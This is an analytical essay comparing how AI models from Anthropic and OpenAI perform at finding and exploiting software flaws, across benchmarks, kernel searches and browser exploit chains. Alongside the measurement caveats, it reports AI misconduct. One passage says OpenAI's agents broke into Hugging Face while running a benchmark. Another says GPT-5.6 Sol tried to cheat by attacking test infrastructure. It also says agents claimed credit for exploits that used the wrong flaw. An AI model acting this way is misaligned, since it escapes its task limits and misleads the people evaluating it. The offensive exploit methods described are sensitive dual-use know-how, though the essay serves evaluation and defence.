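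Which column matters most depends on the purpose. A company deciding how urgently to patch one flaw needs to know whether that flaw is exploitable. An attacker can use any flaw that provides a way in, and by that standard GPT-5.5 was nearly level with Mythos Preview. In some attempts, a model found a more useful bug close to the assigned one and used it instead. More rarely, a model dropped the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched the program for another way in.

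The models differed most on the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one. Kernel exploits are difficult because many processes share the same memory, success can depend on timing the attacker does not fully control, and a crash leaves little information.

Defences stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 achieved code execution in the V8 engine, starting from an input that crashed only a debugging version and caused a harmless error in the release version. It failed with the defences back on. The surviving exploits show that these protections no longer guarantee safety, but a score from an undefended target is weak evidence of how well a model would attack a properly protected one.

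A model can also score low for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7, although newer than Opus 4.6, succeeded on only seven tasks because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even with the external filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt.

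### OpenAI's later ExploitGym scores

OpenAI's models have scored much higher on ExploitGym since then, but the published figures come from different versions of the test:

| Model | Score | Date of report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120 of 898) | May 2026 | Two hours per task, safety filters off |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | June 2026 | Limits unclear |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | June 2026 | Limits unclear |
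| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | September 2026 | No time limit, no production safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | September 2026 | No time limit, no production safeguards |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5%, as reported | November 2026 | Limits unclear |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its second score is nearly double its first. The set of tasks was probably the same, because the 25.95% that Machine Heart reports matches 233 successes out of 898. More time or a better harness could explain the rise. In the original experiment, the two strongest models ran out of time on 24% and 36% of the tasks.

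The set of tasks also changed, and later results reportedly use a revised offline version with 869 tasks. OpenAI had a pressing reason to rebuild the test environment, because its agents were running the ExploitGym benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face. By August, OpenAI had moved to a new internal implementation that was isolated and closely monitored. Without internet access, a model cannot look for solutions online, which could lower its score even if its ability has not changed.

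OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether models would cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests described in OpenAI's safety update, and Astra never did. The check matters for the benchmark as well as for safety, because an exploit score is only meaningful if the model worked on the problem it was given.

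Sol and Astra can be compared more reliably than the models in the first and last rows of the table, because OpenAI tested both without the usual six-hour limit and reported them together. Astra's success rate was 1.4 times Sol's, and it used substantially fewer tokens. The success rate in the last row is 3.6 times that in the first, from six months earlier, and 1.9 times GPT-5.5's June score. Neither ratio is a sound measure of how much OpenAI's models improved, because the test conditions differed and GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model. Such differences even affect the order of the models, as GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score is higher than that of Sol, which came out later.

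The same OpenAI table gives scores of 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30.4% for Mythos 5.1, but lists them as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the names of their more restricted versions. OpenAI mentions lifting the time limit only for its own two models, which makes the comparison with Claude less certain than the one between Sol and Astra. OpenAI says the change had little effect because its models work so quickly.

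Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though OpenAI considers ExploitBench the harder test. ExploitBench leaves more defences on and gives the model less information. But many of ExploitGym's flaws came from automated tools that look for crashes, and some may be impossible to exploit, which could explain the lower score. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, but it is well above what the May results showed. All the runs by Wang and colleagues combined, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 tasks, while Astra's score corresponds to more than 360 under either task count.

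### Remembered flaws and newer tests

Old flaws carry the same risk of contamination as public puzzles. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs.

A model can also use a flaw it remembers in place of the one it was assigned. Gooding describes an example from OpenAI in which Astra failed on the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one. An old build of V8 contains every flaw that its developers have fixed since, so a model that remembers one good exploit might be able to use it in several tasks. ExploitGym has a judge to catch such substitutions. ExploitBench scans the transcripts for cheating, but its automatic checks for the higher tiers test what the exploit can do, and no judge decides which flaw the model used. A perfect score on old flaws is therefore weaker evidence that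 a model can exploit the flaws it was assigned.

Memory doesn't explain all of the models' successes. Mythos Preview's reliable V8 exploit used a technique that Lee had not seen in public. The flaw that GPT-5.4 turned from a debugging crash into code execution became known only in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Complete exploits are also unavailable for many of ExploitGym's tasks. For SCONE-bench, a test of simulated thefts from smart contracts, Anthropic used only attacks reported after the models' training cutoffs.

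In response, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with 20 high-severity V8 flaws from June to August 2026, taken from 13 stable releases of Chrome. The model has to achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's chart.

The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference between the models. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and says Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39% is about 3.4 times that, still a much larger gap than the one between 78.5% and 100% on the old flaws. With only 20 flaws, a few easy or impossible ones could change the result considerably. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, Astra's score must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit, so it isn't a simple count of exploited flaws.

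Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is consistent with contamination in the old test, but it does not measure how much there was. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. A fairer check would compare old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same version of the browser.

OpenAI also tested Astra on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark where a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. This suggests a real difference in skill, though reverse engineering is only one part of writing an exploit.

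OpenAI had intended to test only known flaws, but while working on the 20 recent ones, Astra also discovered two that V8's developers did not know about and used them in an exploit chain. These accidental zero-day discoveries are the clearest evidence that Astra was not relying on recall alone.

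## Searching real software for unknown flaws

By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, and its successes on old flaws might have come partly from memory. Carlini and colleagues therefore searched current software for zero-days, previously unknown flaws that no model can have memorised. Maintainers could also fix any flaws the search found.

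Nobody knows how many flaws a real program such as the Linux kernel contains, so a team that finds 500 can't tell whether that is most of them or a small fraction. ExploitBench, by contrast, has 41 flaws, and a model that exploits all of them can't score any higher. Somebody also has to check each flaw found in real software, and outsiders usually can't see it until the maintainers have released a fix.

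AI models' first discoveries of unknown flaws in real software came one or two at a time. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. In May 2025, the security researcher Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* how he found an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code using OpenAI's o3 model without any tools or harness. That August, Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws found by Big Sleep.

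Heelan had first tested the models on a flaw he already knew about in the same code. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. The gap between 8 and 3 could be luck, but the gap between 8 and 0 is unlikely to be. When Heelan gave o3 a larger part of the code, about 12,000 lines, it reported the flaw he hadn't known about.

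### How Anthropic runs a search

Anthropic searched with the simple harness described earlier. Each copy of the model got its own file, which kept the team from finding the same bug hundreds of times. In a final check, the model discarded correct reports of bugs that would affect almost nobody.

Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports by hand, starting with the most severe, before any maintainer sees them. This protects volunteer maintainers from large numbers of bad reports, but it is slow, and Carlini and colleagues expect they may eventually have to relax the requirement.

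The team mostly looks for memory errors. The major operating systems and browsers are written in languages that allow such errors, and experts have audited that code so often that few easy bugs are left. Memory errors are also the easiest kind to confirm automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real.

That record doesn't apply to logic flaws. Mythos Preview found ways to log in without a password or a second authentication code, and errors in cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted traffic. Because these flaws don't cause a crash, a reviewer has to work out what the software was supposed to do and decide whether the model has found a way around it.

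Anthropic also searched programs whose source code is secret. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then looked for flaws in the reconstruction and checked them against the original. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found flaws in browsers and operating systems, including smartphone firmware flaws that gave full control of the device. None had a public patch when they wrote, so outsiders could not inspect them.

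### One test on a thousand projects

Anthropic's best evidence of how fast its models are improving comes from a less publicised test. The company regularly runs them on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes such software, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each model gets one run at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

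| Worst crash reached | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The targets, the number of runs and the grading were the same for every model, so a larger search can't explain the difference. Memory can't explain much of it either, because the ten programs that Mythos Preview took control of were fully patched, and a flaw the model remembered from a public report would probably no longer have worked.

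Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The difference was larger at the top tier, where Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. Tests on known flaws showed a similar pattern, with a modest rise in CyberGym scores and a jump in working exploits. But ten is a small number, and a growth rate can't be calculated from zero. Opus 4.6 could have had a real chance of one or two successes in 7,000 runs and still have ended up with none.

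The test is also weak evidence of how many of these programs an attacker could take over in practice. Ten of the 7,000 runs succeeded, or one in 700. Tier 5 is just short of arbitrary code execution, and the finished product may have other checks protecting an entry point that a tester can reach.

### From hundreds of flaws to thousands

The widely reported totals came from open-ended searches. Anthropic had reported about 500 flaws found with Opus 4.6. In April, when it announced Project Glasswing, it claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical.

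When Carlini and colleagues wrote, contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by hand, a small part of that larger total. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the rest of the reports held up as well, the search would have produced over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

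The sample is large enough to support that argument. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of exact agreement would be between about 84% and 93%. Even if the model had overrated every flaw on which it and the contractors disagreed, about 890 of every thousand flaws it rated critical would still be critical.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic sent the most severe reports to the contractors first, so the 198 they reviewed were not a random sample. These reports may have been clearer and better documented than those still waiting for review. The contractors may also have seen the model's rating before giving their own, and people's ratings tend to drift towards a number they have already seen.

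The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On a typical four-level scale (low, medium, high and critical), a model that rated every flaw "high" would be within one level for all flaws except those that were actually low.

The sample makes it plausible that Mythos Preview found a very large number of serious flaws, but the totals are projections. A severity rating also doesn't show that anyone can build an attack from the flaw.

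### What a find costs

The most serious flaw found in Anthropic's OpenBSD search was a 27-year-old error that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. An attacker could use it to keep knocking a company's network offline, but not to break in. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

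An average run therefore cost at most $20, so $50 would pay for two or three. If about one run in a thousand finds a flaw that serious, a team spending $50 would have roughly a 0.25% chance of finding one.

The search also produced several dozen other findings. The average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding, but that average includes much less important bugs. A similar search of FFmpeg, the video library, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found several flaws, three of which the maintainers had fixed by version 8.1. Carlini and colleagues don't give a total cost for the whole Mythos Preview search, so outsiders can't calculate how many flaws it found per dollar.

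Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur and security hobbyist, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu servers. It took two hours, but Justicz knew where to look because he had found a flaw in the same code years before. In all, he spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits.

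### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI described the largest published search of this kind in a November 2026 post. In mid-October, it had run an automated pipeline on the then-latest Linux kernel, using a model the post did not name. TechRadar wrote in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that the post read a bit like guerrilla marketing. A day after publishing the post, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber and confirmed that it was the model used.

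One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach. A second group searched that code, and a third tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Other agents then tried to turn the best candidates into attacks on machines with desktop Linux's standard protections switched on. An attack succeeded if it raised an ordinary user to *root*, the administrator account with full control of the machine.

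The main figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Enter.co's *OpenAI* adds the number of lines searched, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* gives the number of previously unknown flaws.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code searched | About 2.8 million lines, 7% of the kernel |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308, within 12 hours |
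| Flaws the agents could trigger | 1,724, after 30 hours |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Distinct flaws that were previously unknown | 588 |

News reports differ on what the 948 are. Fernholz calls them "potential issues", which would make them unconfirmed, but that description fits the 2,308 suspected flaws OpenAI started with. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI as referring to "948 local privilege escalation (LPE) exploits", meaning attacks that turn an ordinary user into root. Both "exploits" and "flaws" are defensible, because OpenAI grouped 1,169 working exploits by the flaw they used and got 948 groups.

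Not all of the 948 were zero-days. By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, kernel developers had patched 61 of them, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. That leaves 588, which matches the figure for previously unknown flaws. The other 360 are also working attacks, but someone else had found those flaws too.

OpenAI's reviewers also caught the agents getting credit for exploits that used the wrong flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the assigned one. Those exploits would still work for an attacker, but they would make a researcher's count of exploitable flaws inaccurate. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Help Net Security reports that security researchers review every exploit and patch before anything goes to the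 maintainers.

All 948 exploits require an account on the machine, as did Mythos Preview's Linux attacks in April. This limits who can use them, but it matters less on a computer that many people share, or where an attacker has already broken into one program and wants access to the rest of the machine.

### Comparing OpenAI's models on Linux

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier exploited 166 flaws using the same testing system. About three months later, the new model exploited 948, which is 5.7 times as many.

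Much of that increase came from spending more. According to Enter.co, the July run cost $513,690, or about $3,100 per exploited flaw, and the October run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and got 2.4 times as many exploited flaws per dollar, which together account for the 5.7-fold increase in exploited flaws.

The gain per dollar is the better measure of how much the model improved, but it is imperfect. Each extra dollar usually finds fewer flaws once the easy ones are gone, so the ratio of 2.4 may understate the improvement. OpenAI also sets the prices of its own models, and a price change would alter the ratio without any change in skill. Sol may also have refused some work that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to accept.

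Two other OpenAI counts don't belong in this comparison. In June The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 Linux root exploits among the results of the Daybreak programme. The 24 look like a running tally of Daybreak's work, with no budget attached, so comparing them with the 948 would not show a fortyfold rise in four months. In August The Hacker News reported a claim of over 400 flaws that "can lead to privilege escalation" in an unnamed kernel, which is a looser standard than a working attack.

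OpenAI also tried the pipeline on a harder target, adapted from Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays researchers who break into a version of Linux with extra defences and fewer ways in. The pipeline produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours at a cost of $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Google's programme had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day root exploits from all entrants so far in 2026. Google had not accepted OpenAI's 21, so the two counts aren't fully comparable.

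OpenAI's estimate of the 948 exploits' value is much less convincing. OpenAI multiplied their number by $20,000 and $70,000, the amounts two hacking contests have paid for a single Linux root exploit, to get a range of $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Contests pay that much because such exploits are scarce, so no buyer would pay the same for the nine-hundredth.

In a sample of 166 of the agents' exploits, OpenAI's researchers also found at least ten attack techniques they had never seen. Outside kernel experts told OpenAI that the techniques were new to them too. Sol exploited 166 flaws in July, so the sample may consist of its exploits. If so, the new techniques came from Sol, the older model.

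### Firefox and Sandbox Bench

GPT-6 Cyber's Firefox results are smaller but have better outside support. Help Net Security reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, not OpenAI, rated as high severity. According to ETV Bharat, the model also identified 30 known flaws that were more serious than people had thought. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found new high-severity flaws and helped Mozilla ship fixes.

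Bug counts can fall even as models improve. Opus 4.6 reported 112 real Firefox bugs to Mozilla, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber found 81, but the second count includes only high-severity bugs. Earlier AI models had also searched Firefox several times before GPT-6 Cyber did, so the easier flaws were presumably gone.

It is just as easy to overestimate a model when it searches software that no capable model has searched before. The first thorough search finds bugs that went unnoticed for decades, so the model looks better than it would on Firefox. In a mock power plant run by the industrial security company Dragos, GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in engineering software for electrical protection equipment. This shows that the model can find its way around unfamiliar industrial systems, but it is hard to judge how difficult the flaws were to find without knowing how well anyone had checked that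 software before.

Sandbox Bench avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same flaws, almost all of them zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges to Sol's one, a lead that is unlikely to be luck. But with only 22 challenges, each one changes a model's score by 4.5 percentage points. The result could also depend on how OpenAI found the flaws. If its own models helped, the set would lean towards flaws that such models are good at.

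A zero-day is a good test question only until the maintainers publish a fix. Later models may train on that fix, so the testers then need a new flaw. OSS-Fuzz lasts longer as a test because Anthropic can keep the same list of projects and test their current code, though the targets then change a little each time.

### Finds that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders have had to trust the developer's count for most of the large totals. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this in April and partly addressed it by printing a *hash*, a short string computed from a document, for some of their unpublished finds. Anyone who later gets the document can recompute the string and confirm that it matches, but nobody can reconstruct the document from the string. Anthropic could therefore show that it already had a report in April without telling attackers what was in it.

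The post contains 15 of these hashes, covering reports and attack programs for browsers, Linux, FreeBSD, a smartphone lock screen, cryptography libraries and a few other targets. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

In mid-July 2026 all 15 were still bare hashes, including the one for a certificate flaw that had become public on the day of the post. The deadline for a flaw Anthropic reported on April 7 was August 20, and later reports had later deadlines, so the wait doesn't mean Anthropic had broken its promise. But three months after the announcement, no one had yet been able to use the hashes to check anything.

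Even when Anthropic opens the 15 hashed documents, they will settle only part of the question. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and the file could be empty. An opened file can show that a flaw was real and that Anthropic knew about it in April, but not how many failed runs came before it or how much help the model had. These documents are also a tiny sample of the thousands of claimed flaws, and the company making the claim chose them.

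Patches are a better check, because the maintainers have to agree that there was something to fix. Some reports have overstated progress here too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a claim that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI reported in Linux, Firefox and Brotli, a data compression tool in which GPT-6 Cyber had helped demonstrate a critical flaw. This can't be right for Linux, because OpenAI was still sending reports in November, by which time it had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings, according to NDTV. Writing a candidate patch, which the pipeline did for every flaw, is much quicker than getting maintainers to accept it.

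### Whether weaker models could do the same

If older or smaller models can find the same flaws, part of the rise in the totals comes from people starting to look for them. There is some evidence that older models can. Before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic was finding serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues advised projects that had not yet tried AI searches to start with models already on sale, and expected many of these projects to find hundreds of flaws.

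In one of the showcase finds, Mythos Preview searched hundreds of FreeBSD files for several hours and produced a working attack that gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. It had no human help after the first request. An independent security company showed that Opus 4.6 could also exploit this flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

That result supports Anthropic's claim that the newer model needs less help, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would have found the flaw. Anyone repeating a published discovery already knows which project to search and often which few lines to read, which removes most of the work. A fair test would give the weaker model all of FreeBSD, the same budget and no hints, and count both the real flaws it finds and its false alarms.

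The OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to such a comparison because no model had a hint about where to look. Sonnet 4.6, the smaller and cheaper of the two older models, caused about as many crashes as Opus 4.6, and neither took full control of any program. A cheaper model may therefore do nearly as well at finding flaws that crash a program, and a defender could reasonably spend the savings on more runs.

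## Unaided attacks on hardened browsers and operating systems

When an expert and a model break into a program together, it is hard to tell how much the model could have done alone. Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security company Hacktron, used Claude Opus to build a working exploit chain against Chromium, the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* says the work took about a week, 1,765 requests and $2,283, plus roughly 20 hours of Pedhapati's guidance. Someone without his skills might have spent the same money without getting a working exploit. The target was also an outdated copy of Chromium that came with the chat program Discord.

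In most AI-assisted research, according to OpenAI, a person points the model at a part of the software they know well and keeps it away from dead ends. OpenAI designed its hardest test of GPT-6 Astra to remove that guidance. Experts gave the model a goal, monitored it for safety and checked whether the attack worked, but the rules barred them from offering knowledge or ideas or influencing what it investigated. Astra had to choose what to investigate and avoid dead ends on its own. GPT-5.5 had fallen short of a full exploit chain mainly because it made these choices badly.

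Benchmarks barely test that judgement. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw, and Sandbox Bench guarantees that each challenge contains one. In an attack on a complete product, the model has to find its own flaws and get through every layer of defence, and nobody knows beforehand whether that is possible. A single success verified by experts proves that the model can carry out the whole attack.

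One success doesn't show how often the model can succeed. A model that could break into only a quarter of all hardened targets would still have a one in sixteen chance of breaking into both of two targets picked at random. Testers can't easily do more runs to find out, because each one can take a day or more and needs expert supervision. Even in "unaided" attacks, people choose the target, supply the source code and tools, and decide whether the result counts.

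### OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and exploit primitives in Chromium and Firefox but "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested".

The announcement gives no time or token budget for that test, so a longer run or a better harness might have changed the result. The result might also be due to chance. If Sol had a 30% chance of success against each browser, it would have failed against both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). On this measure Sol looked no better than GPT-5.5, although its benchmark scores were higher.

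Astra completed the task in tests that OpenAI described in early September. The model worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at the Ultra setting. It had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, helper agents that work on parts of a problem in parallel. OpenAI supplied the target's source code, working copies of the program and a few common research tools, such as debuggers.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

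Without the experts' check, OpenAI would have reported a success against a less protected target than it intended. Their correction was a form of human help, though Astra seems to have learned from it only that the target had changed, not how to attack it. The correction also showed roughly how much protection the missing defences added, which was a delay of at most half a day for a model that already had a working attack.

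The 41 hours are a poor measure of the total effort. If all 64 subagents had worked the whole time, the total would have been 2,624 hours, or about 109 days of continuous work by one agent. The real figure is probably lower, since 64 was a maximum. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't include a cost.

Astra's operating-system attack took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user root access on a hardened configuration. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the latest version of the source code.

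OpenAI's two accounts of this attack differ. *Path to Astra* says that the model chained multiple flaws together, while the system card, published two days later, says that the model "used one vulnerability to finish an end-to-end exploit". The system card is more detailed, and its wording suggests that a single flaw was enough. If so, only the browser result shows that Astra can combine flaws to get through successive layers of defence.

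OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some systems might still be unpatched. It also left out how many attempts Astra made and how many failed. The system card refers to "several" evaluations on targets "including" the browser and the operating system, so Astra may have failed to break other targets. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

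Astra is very likely a better attacker than Sol, given its lead on Sandbox Bench, but the browser tests can't show how much OpenAI's models improved at breaking into browsers in the ten weeks between the two announcements. Astra's unnamed browser could have been an easier target than Chromium or Firefox, and Sol may have had less time or fewer subagents. A fair comparison would give Sol the same browser release, 64 subagents and 41 hours, and would run each model several times.

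### Anthropic's April chains

Anthropic reported complete browser attacks almost five months before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that, in one case, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape two sandboxes, one around the process that displays web pages and another that the operating system enforces.

Anthropic's Firefox trial could not have shown such an escape because its stand-in for the browser had no outer sandbox. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that Mythos Preview's ability both to build primitives and to combine them into complete attacks had worried them most in internal testing.

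The public evidence for the April browser chains is thin, because the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic published hashes in place of the reports. Tests on already patched flaws give better evidence of how often the model fails. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working code-execution exploits for 8 of them without help. It also produced 8 full chains from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, and these gave a low-privilege user complete control of the machine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that in the April Linux test, the model picked out 40 of 100 disclosed flaws as potentially exploitable and succeeded with more than half of those.

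The model failed on more than half of the Firefox and Windows patches, even though a patch shows where the flaw is. These rates don't translate directly into the odds of breaking an unfamiliar target. A model looking for zero-days has to find the flaws first, which is harder, but it can drop any flaw it can't exploit and try another, since it needs only enough usable flaws to build one exploit chain.

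### Five attacks from an unreleased model

On October 27, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five more attacks. They came from an internal research model that the company had not released and had used "over the past few months" to look for critical flaws. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) describe what each one achieved:

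| Target | What the attack achieved | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Ran a program outside the browser's sandbox | A user who opens a malicious web page |
| Safari | Read browsing history, cookies and data from other sites where the user was logged in | A user who opens a malicious web page |
| Android (Pixel 9) | Copied photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection |
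| Windows | Crashed a server, repeatedly if the attacker wished | A network connection to a server that accepts HTTP/3, a recent web protocol |
| Linux | Ran commands as root on a remote server, without a password | A network connection to a server that accepts Multipath TCP, a way of using several network routes at once |

Anthropic calls all five attacks "attack chains", but some are more impressive than others. Only the Chrome and Linux attacks let an attacker run code of their choice. The Windows attack steals nothing, and Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* describes it as using a single flaw, so it isn't a chain in the usual sense. The Linux attack used one flaw twice, first to learn the layout of the server's memory and then to take control.

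The Chrome attack is the closest match to Astra's browser result. It used four flaws. The first let the model corrupt memory in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the second let it escape V8's sandbox and control the process that displays web pages. The third revealed the memory layout of the more privileged browser process, and the fourth, in a login feature, let the model run code there. In the demonstration, the Mac's Calculator app opened a few seconds after the page loaded. Security researchers often open a calculator to show that they could start any program, because it does no damage.

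The Chrome chain used four flaws. The figure of 62 in many headlines and summaries is the total of all Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported to Google. Google rated all of them high or critical and had fixed them by Chrome 156. Thirteen could help an attacker escape the sandbox, and 21 could help take over the process that displays web pages.

The Linux figure of 53 minutes is how long the finished attack takes against a server. ITHome's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* breaks it down into 48 minutes to leak a memory address and 5 minutes to run commands. The model presumably needed much longer to find the flaw and write the exploit, so the figure shouldn't be compared with the 12 hours Astra spent on its operating-system attack, which include the research. The two attacks also differ in reach. Anthropic's works over a network with no account on the machine, but RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android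 за секунди* notes that it depends on a specific network configuration, so most Linux servers may not be exposed.

### New flaws and old dates

The model found previously unknown flaws for the October attacks, and software makers had fixed most or all of them by the time Anthropic published. The fixes provide a partial outside check on Anthropic's account. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* notes that Google's October 20 release notes for Chrome 156 credit Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" with finding several flaws. Apple gave a similar credit when it fixed the main Safari flaw.

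The other three cases are less settled. Anthropic said Google had fixed the Android flaws, but Mynavi News reports that The Hacker News could not find the fixes in public records. Anthropic placed the Windows flaw in the code that handles QUIC, the network protocol beneath HTTP/3, but it is listed in the public record under a different component, HTTP.sys. The Linux kernel's developers had published a fix, but not all of the companies and volunteers who package Linux for users had passed it on.

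A credit from Google or Apple confirms that a flaw was real, but not that a model built the attack or that the attack ran as described. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* makes the same point about all the attacks, noting that there was no evidence anyone had independently repeated them.

The publication date is also a poor guide to when the model acquired these skills. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April 2026, according to ITHome, so Anthropic must have found it by then, around the time it announced Mythos Preview. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details. If it did so for the Chrome chain, Google had fixed those four flaws by mid-September, and the model had found them earlier, perhaps before OpenAI announced Astra's browser attack. Measuring progress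 from April to October would therefore count work that began in the spring as an autumn result.

### How much people contributed

Anthropic says humans played a small role in October, but it describes that role less precisely than OpenAI did for Astra. ITHome reports that researchers wrote the initial prompts and the model then found the flaws and wrote the exploits by itself. According to Punto Informatico, the researchers ran many agents in parallel for several months, and Anthropic did not explain how much the researchers contributed at each step.

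TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* reports that, in the Windows case, the researchers gave the model the compiled files and reverse-engineering tools, and asked it to reconstruct the source code first, as in Anthropic's earlier searches of closed software. This method is sensible, but it came from people. If the researchers also chose the component, they did some of the searching that OpenAI's rules left to Astra.

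These results can't establish which company's model is the better attacker. OpenAI stated a clear rule about human help, but outsiders can't tell which browser Astra broke. Anthropic named its targets, and Google and Apple confirmed some of the flaws, but it is unclear which work was the model's and which was the researchers'. The companies also attacked different targets and almost certainly spent different amounts.

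Mynavi News reports that Anthropic ended its post by claiming that anyone could now develop exploits like these without human intervention. The October attacks don't support such a broad claim, because a specialist team carried them out with a model the public couldn't use. Anthropic's work on patched flaws is more relevant to ordinary attackers, because it found that the company's publicly available models can also build working exploits once the company turns off their safeguards. The safeguards, rather than any lack of skill in the models, are therefore the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to use these models on unpatched machines.

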